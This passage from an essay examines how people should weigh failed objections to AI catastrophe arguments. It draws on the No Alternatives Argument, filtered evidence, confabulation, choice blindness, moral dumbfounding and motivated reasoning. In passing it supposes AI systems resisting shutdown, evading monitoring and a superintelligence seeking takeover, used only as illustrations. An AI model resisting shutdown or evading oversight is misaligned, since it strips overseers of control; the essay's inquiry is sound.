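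The independence condition is more doubtful. The argument concerns machines that nobody has built, and our ignorance about them probably both makes sound objections harder to find and leaves more of them undiscovered. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (Herzberg, 2014) proves a more general theorem that doesn't need independence. But the theorem shows only that credence should rise, not by how much. If the reader thinks any decisive objection has an 80% chance of being the hard-to-find kind, her credence rises only to 12.2%.

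The condition about further information may fail too. If critics can't find a sound objection because nobody understands how advanced AI systems will behave, that ignorance would also make the systems harder to control. The critics' failure would then be evidence of danger even to someone who already knew how many sound objections exist.

Physicists can usually agree on whether anyone has produced a rival theory, but people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about whether anyone has produced a sound objection. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, thinks he has produced several. If an advocate counts an objection as failed whenever he is satisfied with his own answer to it, he assumes most of what the argument is supposed to establish.

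### Criticisms and Dawid's reply

Philippe van Basshuysen (2015) disputes the inference that a theory is more probable if it has fewer alternatives. Scientists have worked out one particular theory rather than drawn it at random, he argues, and it isn't obvious why that theory should be less probable with a million unknown rivals than with a hundred. To conclude that it is less probable, one must treat either all the rivals as equally probable or the scientists' choice of theory as evidence for it. The first is hard to justify for theories nobody has thought of. The second assumes that evidence from outside a theory's subject matter can support it, which is what the proof was meant to show.

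He also offers a counterexample in which ten rival theories each have a probability of 10% and the first five imply some background claim. When the first theory drops out, the background claim becomes less probable, so he lowers the other four theories that imply it to about 9.9%. But the background claim became less probable only because the first theory dropped out, so he counts the same evidence twice. His revised figures also add up to slightly more than 100%. Applying Bayes' rule once raises each of the nine remaining theories to 11.1%.

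Van Basshuysen's main criticism has some force in physics, but it is weaker against the version of the argument about objections. A sound objection is by definition a reason to doubt the conclusion, so we don't need a principle about unknown theories to explain why fewer sound objections would make the conclusion more probable.

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the theorem can't guarantee more than negligible confirmation, a criticism that applies to both versions. He holds that the confirmation is significant only if one adjusts the initial probabilities for the number of alternatives in an implausible way. A second reader might give only a 5% chance that there is no decisive objection, and otherwise agree with the first. When the critics fail, she mostly learns that the subject is difficult. Her probability that decisive objections are hard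 to find rises from 50% to 79%, while her credence in catastrophe rises only from 2.9% to 3.6%.

Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary initial probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. He accepts in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) that the argument can't be shown to be significant on its own, since scientists may not have been clever or diligent enough to find the alternatives. He thinks a field's record of success can rule this out. If earlier theories without known rivals usually passed their tests, a shortage of alternatives can explain that success, while the scientists' limitations can't. It also helps if a theory explains things it wasn't designed to explain. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023),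 a theory needs at least two of these three kinds of support for the confirmation to be significant.

The study of AI catastrophe has no comparable record of similar arguments about new technologies that survived their critics and then proved correct, and the many failed prophecies of the end of the world count against such predictions. Dawid and colleagues see the same obstacle to using their argument in philosophy, where theories have no record of empirical testing. A person can still take the failure of objections as evidence for AI catastrophe, but has to estimate its strength from what they know about the particular search for objections.

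### When having no reason for a claim counts against it

Sceptics can use the same mathematics. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, begin with a remark by the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who took the absence of a good argument for God's existence as a good argument against it. They replace the number of alternatives with the number of good arguments for a claim. The more good arguments there are, the more probable the claim is, and the more probable it is that someone who looks will find one. Failing to find one therefore lowers the claim's probability, under conditions almost identical to those of the No Alternatives Argument. (Menon rejects the analogy between the two.)

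So a sceptic who has looked hard for a good argument for AI catastrophe and found none is right to become more sceptical. But someone who argues that catastrophe is likely can just as fairly cite the lack of a good argument for safety. Eva and Hartmann say that people who consider only one of these absences will generally be guilty of "selective epistemic vision". If failing to find a good argument for catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and failing to find a good argument for safety has a ratio of 2, they cancel out, and someone who started with a 10% credence in catastrophe should stay at 10%.

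Eva and Hartmann allow an exception for cases where only one side needs arguments. Hanson thought existence claims were like this. Nobody has independent proof that there are no green goblins, but the lack of any reason to believe in them is enough to reject them. Sceptics who place the whole burden of proof on those who warn of AI catastrophe treat it the same way. The comparison is poor because safety also depends on things that may not happen, such as a halt to progress or reliable control of powerful systems. People can give reasons to expect these, so a failure to find good ones is evidence too.

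### Who chose the objections

Most readers see a list of objections and replies that somebody has put together, rather than a search for objections. The list is filtered evidence, meaning evidence that someone has selected before it reaches the reader.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the problem with a biased coin. It either lands heads two-thirds of the time or lands tails two-thirds of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky says that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. Three possible rules give very different answers:

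| The speaker's rule | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Choose three tosses in advance and report them, whatever they are | 89% |
| Report three of the heads, chosen at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head | 6% |

The three heads really occurred in each case. Under the last rule, the listener can work out that the other seven tosses were tails. An advocate who publishes the replies that work and leaves out the objections he can't answer follows something like the middle rule, so his list is much weaker evidence than an equally long list that someone else chose in advance.

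The likelihood ratio of a convincing reply also depends on who produced it. Suppose a skilled advocate has a 95% chance of producing a convincing reply to a given objection if a catastrophe is coming and a 90% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, which raises a credence of 10% to 10.5%. Ten independent replies of this strength would raise it to 16%. But replies from the same advocate aren't independent, because the first few reveal how good he is at answering objections, and the rest then add very little. His failure to answer an objection would be much stronger evidence than a success, because the ratio would be 0.05/0.10, or 1/2, which lowers a credence of 10% to 5.3%.

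Suppose a panel of hostile experts spends months looking for a serious flaw in the argument and reports that it can't find one. The chance of this is 60% if a catastrophe is coming and 20% if it isn't, a ratio of 3, so the reader's credence rises from 10% to 25%. If the panel does find a flaw, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 1/2, and her credence falls to 5.3%, just as it did when the advocate failed. The panel's failure is more informative than the advocate's success because she thought it much less likely, giving it a 24% chance rather than 90.5%.

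These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an opponent's short admission may deserve more weight than a debater's polished answers. The experts must be honest as well as hostile. If they would report a flaw whatever they found, their reporting one is not evidence that it exists, though an admission that they found none would be very strong evidence that the argument is sound.

### How much a clever arguer can show

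In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky contrasts a curious inquirer with a clever arguer hired to persuade buyers that a box contains a diamond. The inquirer examines the boxes before writing down a conclusion, so the conclusion depends on what is in them. The arguer writes down the conclusion first, so it is evidence only of which box's owner paid more. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) replies that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so a convincing argument is still some evidence. Both points are correct. The arguer's opinion is not evidence about the diamond, but the quality of his case may be, as long as it would probably have been worse if he were wrong.

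The point at which an arguer stops is also evidence. Yudkowsky explains in a comment that the listener's credence should rise with each point the arguer makes and then drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because the listener now knows that he has nothing more to add. Another commenter observed that people usually lead with their best arguments, so a weak opening is already a bad sign. If a long list of rebuttals omits the objection a reader finds most persuasive, she has some evidence that the author had no good reply. The evidence is stronger if the objection is well known.

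Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who knows a subject well enough to resent an argument probably knows the best arguments on the other side, so has no reason to suspect the speaker of hiding more. The risk of being misled by filtered evidence is greatest for someone first hearing about a subject from one side. Courts address this by having a prosecution and a defence, so that somebody has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works less well for questions with many sides or unobvious answers, and AI risk is such a question.

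### Listeners who can't tell good arguments from bad

The likelihood ratio also depends on the listener's judgement. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different ancient history, and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another. At least some had to be wrong, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in that field and accepted the view of academic archaeologists.

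Alexander calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness and defends it with Bayes' rule. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his original credence. But he trusts his own reasoning in most matters, and he grants that only people who lack this attitude can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

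A layperson who hears an expert refute every objection to the case for AI catastrophe may reasonably say that she can't fault the replies but has heard equally good ones from people who turned out to be wrong. An advocate may find this maddening, but the layperson is reporting a fact about how reliably she judges arguments. However, her position gives her no reason to accept reassuring arguments either, since they may be just as deceptive, and it doesn't settle what her original credence should have been. Alexander could fall back on a consensus of archaeologists, but AI researchers have reached no consensus about the risk.

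### Sceptics who answer only weak arguments

Like advocates, sceptics sometimes choose easy targets. LeCun's point about the urge to dominate answers a claim that the basic argument doesn't make. A sceptic could also write a whole book refuting film plots without addressing that argument.

How much a sceptic's refutations should lower credence in AI catastrophe depends on how probable those refutations would be if a catastrophe were coming. Any popular claim attracts bad arguments, so a competent sceptic will find some to refute whether or not the danger is real. If the chance of a convincing refutation is 90% when a catastrophe is coming and 95% when it isn't, the refutation should lower a credence of 10% only to 9.5%. Guive's rule about bad arguments adds little to the sceptic's case here, because a sceptic who picks out the worst arguments gives the listener no chance to hear a good one.

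A sceptic can make the exercise informative by asking advocates to name the version of the argument they consider strongest. If they then concede that this version has a flaw, their concession is evidence against the argument, because they would be much less likely to make it if the argument were sound.

### What makes a search for objections informative

A failed search is strong evidence only if it would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. Several features make this more likely:

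- **Able and motivated critics.** They need to understand both the technology and the argument, and to gain something by finding a flaw. People who already accept the conclusion tend to stop looking once they have an answer that satisfies them.
- **Enough time.** Dawid's version of the argument requires an intense search over a considerable period. Time doesn't guarantee agreement, however, and forecasters have debated AI risk for weeks without converging.
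- **Objections chosen by the critics.** The critics should also have a say in whether a reply succeeds. Otherwise the advocate can restate an objection in a weaker form and declare it refuted.
- **A record of flaws found in similar arguments.** If a group of critics has examined ten arguments with known flaws and found nine of them, its failure to find a flaw in the next one means much more than the failure of a group with no record. This is the nearest substitute for the record of success that Dawid relies on in physics.

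Few published exchanges about AI risk come close to this standard. Turing, Bengio and PauseAI chose which objections to answer and judged their own replies. MIRI answered points that Cegłowski had chosen, but it paraphrased them and also judged its own replies. The exchange over *AI Survival Stories* did better, because independent philosophers chose what to attack and received public replies. In response to their criticism, the replies accepted a fifth survival story and clarified what the paper's challenges to alignment were meant to show.

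Advocates who want the failure of objections to count as evidence therefore have a reason to support their critics. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, makes the same point about physics, arguing that his view favours pursuing rival research programmes over suppressing them. Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, worries more about judging theories without experiments, and holds that developing many rival theories matters even more when tests are scarce. For AI risk, this would mean paying capable sceptics to spend a year on the argument and publishing whatever they find.

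## Whether the reasons people give are the causes of their beliefs

People who reject Yudkowsky's ideas about superintelligence sometimes tell him they see no reason to believe someone without a PhD. Yudkowsky argues in *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008) that getting a PhD wouldn't persuade them. They would answer that plenty of people have one, and that he should come back when he has tenure at a major university. He suspects it would take something like a Nobel Prize for a stranger's credentials to outweigh the impression that an idea sounds wrong.

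According to Yudkowsky, people dismiss the idea of AI catastrophe at once because it reminds them of science fiction or a doomsday cult. If someone then asks why, they look for a justification and stop when they find one that sounds good, whether or not it had anything to do with the dismissal. He calls a reason "true" if it decided the matter when the person first rejected the idea, even if it isn't the best reason anyone could give.

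Yudkowsky points out that nobody complains about his missing PhD when he writes about human rationality. He also thinks that people who make such demands rarely change their minds when the demands are met. Critics of Eric Drexler's vision of nanotechnology asked for technical details and a PhD. Drexler spent six years producing both, and Yudkowsky never heard of any critic who changed their mind as a result. In another version of the essay, Yudkowsky says the same of MIRI. After people complained that it had neither code nor credentials, it supported a software project and appointed a professor as director of research, but he says only its association with famous people seemed to make it more credible.

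This evidence is thin. Yudkowsky was judging people who had rejected his own ideas, and he doesn't say that he went back and asked them. People can also reasonably want better credentials from someone who makes a stranger claim, which may be why nobody asks for a PhD when the subject is rationality. A commenter on the essay also observed that a person can have more than one true objection.

Yudkowsky's list of what may really cause a lasting disagreement is more useful than his anecdotes. Some causes are innocent, such as specialised knowledge, patterns learned from experience, and intuitions that are hard to put into words. Others are embarrassing, such as an emotional commitment to one outcome, or fear that someone will expose a past mistake. He thinks people should ask themselves whether the reason they have given is the true one, but warns that conversations quickly get worse when people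 psychoanalyse each other in public.

### The causal test

A sticking point is an objection that someone gives as their reason for not accepting a conclusion. A crux is a question whose answer would change that person's credence in the conclusion. Yudkowsky claims that many sticking points are not cruxes.

In principle, one can test whether a stated reason causes a belief by taking the reason away, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the belief changes. But the result is easy to misread.

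The change in a person's credence may be too small to notice. The reader who ruled out a stall in AI progress, for example, raised her credence only from 10% to 14.3%, and would still say that she doubted a catastrophe. An advocate who listens only for "you've convinced me" would conclude that the objection had never mattered to her.

Another difficulty is that each of several reasons may be enough on its own. If it is raining and the car has broken down, the family won't go on a picnic, and fixing the car won't change that. The broken car could still be a real reason for staying home, but to see its effect, one would have to fix it on a dry day.

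The original cause of a belief may also differ from what supports it now. Suppose a man avoids a restaurant because of a bad review, eats there once anyway and gets food poisoning. The review started his dislike, but a retraction would no longer change his mind. Yudkowsky defines the true reason as the original cause, but an advocate needs to know what supports the doubt today.

### Explaining choices by guesswork

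People confabulate when they sincerely give a reason for a belief or choice, but that reason did not cause it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On this view, people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

In their best-known study, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had influenced them, nearly all said no, usually with a worried look, as if the interviewer might be mad.

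In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered what seemed to be unrelated questions. Learning the pair "ocean-moon", for example, made them more likely to say "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

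Some of these explanations may have been correct. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer without a cue, about half of those who gave it after a cue would have done so anyway. For those students, a mother's choice of detergent may really explain the answer. The experiment shows that the cues influenced some students, but not which ones.

A third study compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. For some students, they left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same. If readers could observe what had moved them, they should have judged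 the description's effect more accurately than students who were only guessing.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to explain themselves accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible. "We could just switch it off" is both, so a sceptic who gives it as the reason for their doubt may well be right. But on the same theory, the sceptic would probably give that reason even if it had played no part, because it is so plausible.

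The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks criticise the methods of this research in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). They hold that to test self-knowledge fairly, researchers must ask about the information people actually used. Researchers should also ask promptly, give people good conditions for remembering, and avoid pressing them for a particular answer. Newell and Shanks think shoppers in the stocking study were asked about the wrong thing. The shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. That habit favours the right-most pair, but position matters only because it sets the order of the comparisons, so a shopper who says she judged by quality has described her decision correctly.

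*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related complaint, that researchers confuse a mental process with its cause and then blame introspection for missing the cause. This defends introspection well, and it also suggests that a stated reason can pass the causal test even when the person doesn't know what set off the belief. If someone had proved to the shoppers that all four pairs were identical, most would presumably have given up their preference, even though a difference in quality can't have produced it.

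### Choice blindness

Studies like these compare groups, so they can't identify which individuals gave a false explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem by using a conjuring trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked why the person had chosen it.

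Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when later reports of having noticed something are included. Their explanations of the swapped choices were about as long, detailed and confident as their explanations of real ones. Some participants mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had originally picked, for instance praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out that people had noticed but been afraid to say so.

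The trick also works on moral opinions, which matter more than a preference between two strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9, including one about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so an opponent of surveillance now seemed to support it. Participants caught nearly half of these reversals, usually supposing that they had misread the question. But 69% accepted at least one, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had expressed minutes earlier. People missed almost a third of the reversals even on statements they had rated 1 or 9.

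The political version comes closer to a causal test, because it changes the reasons people think they have and then checks whether their conclusion changes. Before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered 113 voters' answers to a survey of campaign issues, such as petrol tax, until their total score favoured the coalition they opposed. Voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers that they had to justify, and 92% accepted the total as their own. When the researchers asked again how they would vote, 10% had switched sides and 19% had gone from a clear preference to being undecided. An unaltered comparison group hardly moved. (The paper's figure of 48% open to changing sides includes people who were undecided at the start.)

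So some of these people, but not most, seem to have based their votes on their opinions on the issues. About half of the voters who didn't move said they were ignoring the score because of their ideological identity or their past votes.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the same thing before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and got a different result. In face-to-face interviews with 56 people, participants missed 60% of the altered answers they discussed, but nobody changed their vote. They mentioned strong feelings against the other party, or said the questions had not touched on their real political beliefs. Online, where 3,106 people finished the survey, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the rest. That difference could easily be chance.

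The online participants had some reason to ignore their result, because it came from an unexplained "complex algorithm" rather than a total they could check. But the interviews suggest that people can accept that they hold the other side's opinions on several issues and still not consider changing sides. People in the online experiment were also less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed anything wrong.

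People explain swapped choices as fluently as their own, so a fluent, confident and sincere explanation is poor evidence that the stated reason is the real one. The experiments don't show that people usually confabulate, because the researchers needed sleight of hand to get people to defend opinions that weren't their own, and nobody does that to sceptics about AI.

An invented reason may also become a real cause of belief. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers to a political survey, then asked half the participants only to confirm the altered answers and the other half to explain them too. When the participants rated the same issues again about a week later, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers. This shift appeared in both experiments, which had 140 and 232 participants,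 and was considerably larger among those who had explained the answers. Asking a sceptic to defend an offhand objection at length might therefore make it a real cause of their doubt, although these experiments didn't test that.

### Moral dumbfounding

Many advocates have met a listener who runs out of replies and still isn't convinced. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues found something similar in moral arguments when they told people about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex. The siblings use two forms of contraception, never do it again, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said this was wrong. An experimenter then challenged their reasons, reminding those who mentioned birth defects about the contraception and those who mentioned emotional damage that there had been none. Many eventually said they couldn't explain why it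 was wrong but just knew it was. Approval rose only from 20% to 32%.

Haidt used the term "moral dumbfounding" for cases where people keep a moral judgement after they run out of reasons for it. He concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the judgement and that people look for reasons afterwards. If doubts about AI catastrophe worked the same way, replies to the stated objections would have little effect on those doubts.

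Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that most of Haidt's participants probably had a reason all along, which was that they did not believe the story's claim that the siblings' relationship would survive unharmed. The experimenter had ruled that reason out, so repeating it would have made them seem slow or uncooperative. In Royzman and colleagues' own studies, participants tended to reject the story's assurances. The researchers could still manoeuvre them into looking dumbfounded, but the participants later took back their admission that they had no reasons. When the researchers counted only people who accepted that the act was harmless and had no other principle against it, their estimate of dumbfounding fell to about zero. Only 14 people met that standard, so the estimate is rough.

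*Reasons or rationalizations* objects to excluding people who had merely endorsed a reason. The objection is fair, because people may agree with a plausible reason that never influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson's readers did.

People may also object to the risk. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) compares Julie and Mark to a drunk driver who gets home safely. The driver harmed nobody but still did something wrong, because he might have. In a version of the story about first cousins, participants judged the act more wrong the more likely they thought it had been to cause harm (a correlation of 0.64). That correlation alone is weak evidence that perceived risk caused the judgements, because in the next experiment disgust correlated with them more strongly than risk did (0.80 against 0.61). But drawing people's attention to harms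 that could have happened also made them judge such acts more severely, which suggests that perceived risk was one of the causes.

Sometimes people have a reason, but for a different judgement from the one the experimenter asks them to justify. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when asked to justify their opinion of someone's character than when asked to justify condemning a harmless act.

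Arguments about AI can put a listener in the same position. An advocate may ask a sceptic to suppose that a superintelligence exists, wants to take over and can foresee every countermeasure. The sceptic doubts that anyone will build such a thing, but the supposition rules out that objection and they have no other. If they then insist that there will be no catastrophe, they look dumbfounded, even though they have a good reason for their view.

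### How often reasons change moral decisions

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, tested the effect of reasons more directly. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, reasons against it or both, and then chose again. Reasons against the choice changed more minds than reasons for it, but the effect was small, and most people kept their original decision whatever they had read. Participants also rated reasons that supported their choice more favourably.

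This finding is less discouraging for advocates than it sounds. A forced choice between two options records a change only when someone switches options, so a person who went from 95% to 70% sure would count as unmoved. Moral dilemmas also have obvious considerations on both sides, and someone who had already thought of the opposing reasons should not have changed their mind on reading them.

People also change their moral judgements without being persuaded. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* followed participants who judged the same dilemmas on three occasions. Only a small share of the changes came from people who said they had changed their minds after further thought or discussion. People who changed their judgement between the first two sessions were also more likely to change it again by the third, which looks more like wavering than persuasion. So a researcher who refutes an objection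 and then finds a change in belief needs a comparison group to see how much people would have changed anyway.

Reasons do have some effect, though. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral rules, which should not happen if reasons are only afterthoughts. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found that teaching can change opinions on subjects people care about, partly by weakening students' trust in their intuitions. A reply to a single objection may not weaken that trust.

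### Motivated reasoning

Confabulated reasons play no part in producing a belief. In motivated reasoning, where the conclusion a person wants to reach steers their reasoning, the reasons do help produce the belief. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the standard account, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would satisfy a neutral observer. Their wish influences which facts they remember and which rules of inference they apply, so they still feel objective.

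In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who were not at risk, consumption made no difference. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the disease as serious.

If Kunda is right, refuting a motivated sceptic's objection has some use. The sceptic needs a respectable case, so each refutation removes part of it and sends them to look for a replacement. Their doubt depends on the supply of objections, although to an observer it seems not to depend on any of them, because a new one appears whenever an old one fails. If the supply ran out, the sceptic would have to give way, and this is more likely if good objections are scarce than if an unlimited number of passable ones are available.

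In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge studied how people treat arguments they dislike. They gave students arguments about gun control and affirmative action and told them to be even-handed, but the students rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The students spent longer on opposing arguments, mostly thinking of objections, and when they could choose what to read, they tended to choose sources on their own side. Those with strong views or more political knowledge often became more extreme after reading arguments from both sides.

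Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020) that experiments on politically motivated reasoning often can't show that a motive influenced people's reasoning. People on opposite sides of politics want different conclusions, but they also start with different beliefs. Even someone with no preference should trust a source less if it contradicts what they already have good reason to believe.

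Suppose a report says that advanced AI systems will resist being shut down. Alice already gives this claim 90%, and Bob gives it 10%. Neither knows the source, and both think it is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin toss. Bayes' rule gives:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the claim before the report | 90% | 10% |
| Credence that the source is reliable, after the report | 64% | 17% |
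| Credence in the claim after the report | 96% | 25% |

Alice now thinks the source is probably good and Bob thinks it is probably worthless, although neither cares which answer is true. A researcher who measured only their opinions of the source might accuse both of bias.

But both have raised their credence in the claim by the same likelihood ratio of 3. Different starting points explain why Alice and Bob disagree about the quality of the evidence, but in this example Alice and Bob don't move in opposite directions, as some of Taber and Lodge's students did. People can also move in opposite directions without a motive, but only if they disagree about what the evidence means. If a company delays a model over safety concerns, one person may take it as a sign that AI is dangerous and another as a sign that the safeguards work.

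Scrutinizing unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones can also mislead people. Someone who spends ten minutes looking for flaws in one argument and one minute on another will usually find more in the first, even if the two are equally good. To correct for this, they would have to allow for the difference in effort, just as they would allow for how any other filtered evidence was selected.

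### Motives on both sides of the AI debate

People on both sides of the argument about AI catastrophe have something to gain from being right. AI company employees' salaries and shares may depend on the technology's success. Safety researchers and campaigners rely on grants and donations that would shrink if the danger turned out to be small. Academics and commentators on either side have reputations tied to what they have already said in public.

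Beliefs about AI can bring emotional rewards too. It is comforting to think that the future will be all right. The people who build AI get a sense of mission from believing that it will cure diseases, and the people who try to stop it get one from believing that it may kill everyone. Some people may also enjoy seeing a danger that others have missed.

Listing motives like these doesn't show that they have influenced anyone, and since both sides have them, it doesn't favour either. Motives can also conflict within one person, as when a researcher's income depends on AI progress but their peace of mind depends on that progress being slow. Showing that a motive matters would require varying it while keeping the evidence fixed. Kunda's experiment came close to this by comparing people who had a stake in the article's conclusion with people who had none.

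### Evidence that is hard to put into words

Suppose an antiques dealer glances at a vase and says it is a fake. When the owner asks why, she says the glaze is too bright. The owner proves that the glaze is right for the period, but she still thinks the vase is a fake. She may be stubborn, but she has handled thousands of vases and later found out which were genuine, so she may also be responding to something real about the shape or weight that she can't describe.

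If so, she has confabulated in the strict sense, because the glaze did not cause her belief. Her belief may still be well founded. The failure of a person's stated reason therefore does not show that they have no good reason.

The same can be true of doubts about AI catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic starts with a credence of 20% (odds of 1 to 4). She has evidence she can't put into words, with a likelihood ratio of 1/10, and an objection she can state, with a ratio of 1/2. Together these lower her odds to 1 to 80, a credence of 1.2%. If someone refutes the objection, her odds should double to 1 to 40, a credence of 2.4%, and she would still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

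If the objection was only a clumsy attempt to describe the evidence she couldn't express, it had no separate weight. Her odds were 1 to 40 all along, and the refutation should leave them there. Refuting a sticking point can also rationally change nothing when, as described earlier, someone doubts a long argument as a whole without doubting any particular step.

How much to trust such an intuition depends on how the person acquired it. The dealer learned from feedback. Engineers who train AI systems get feedback too, so their hunches about which methods will work may be good even when their explanations are poor. Nobody gets feedback on whether civilisations survive superintelligence, so an unexplained feeling that everything will be fine, or that everyone will die, deserves much less trust. Even so, the quick pattern-matching that Yudkowsky complains about carries some information, given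 the record of failed prophecies.

Refuting someone's stated reason can't show whether they have evidence they can't put into words or have confabulated the reason and have no evidence, because the belief may survive in both cases. Distinguishing the two requires testing what the belief responds to. A dealer who says a vase is fake because of its glaze could examine twenty unfamiliar vases whose origins the tester knows. If she picks out the fakes much more often than chance, she is responding to a real difference, even if she is wrong about the glaze. If a shopper says she chose a pair of stockings for its quality, the tester could shuffle the pairs and ask her to choose again. If she always chose the pair on the right, she would be responding to the order, and her remarks about quality would not reflect any difference between the pairs.

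A researcher could ask a sceptic and a believer in AI catastrophe to forecast events over the next year on which their hunches disagree, such as whether AI systems in use will evade a particular kind of monitoring. A good forecasting record would support a person's hunch, but only on similar questions. The researcher could also show people the same argument with or without an irrelevant detail, such as a picture of a film robot. If the picture made readers more doubtful, and they explained their doubt by saying that people could always switch the AI off, some of them would be confabulating. Refuting that objection would not remove the doubt that the picture had caused.

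## What answering objections does to belief in experiments

When experimenters answer an objection, people's beliefs usually move toward the answer. The change is often small but can last for months, and it can be just as large when the answer is false. Most of these experiments concern facts that somebody already knows, so they are a better guide to how people treat replies in general than to how they treat replies about AI's future.

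### Messages that mention the other side

Suppose a dentist writes a leaflet urging a town to add fluoride to its water. She could give only the reasons in favour, which researchers call a one-sided message. Or she could also mention the worry that people will swallow too much fluoride, and either answer it or not.

The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled 107 studies that made comparisons like this, with 20,111 participants in total, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, messages that answered the objection were more persuasive than one-sided messages and made the communicator more credible. Messages that raised the objection without answering it were less persuasive than ones that never mentioned it. An earlier review, *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, had found the same ranking, and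 *Testing a model of message sidedness* found it again in an experiment with 17 messages.

These differences are real but small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviews 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including this one, and concludes that it matters little which option a persuader picks.

Answering an objection works better than leaving it out, which at first seems odd given the restoration rule. But people who read about public controversies have often heard the objections already, so the reply may address doubts they already had. Readers may also trust a writer more for admitting there is another side.

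### An argument attacked and then defended

Those studies compared different messages. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, followed the same people through an argument, an objection and a reply. They approached 20 people in Dubai, in places such as offices and shopping malls, and gave each of them six sets of statements like this one:

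- **Argument:** The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- **Objection:** Alex got a new battery today, so the battery is working.
- **Reply:** The garage was closed today, so Alex did not get a new battery.

Participants rated the argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 after the argument alone, 4.0 after the argument and objection, and 5.2 after the reply was added. The reply therefore reversed about 63% of the drop caused by the objection, whereas under Pollock's theory it would fully reinstate the conclusion.

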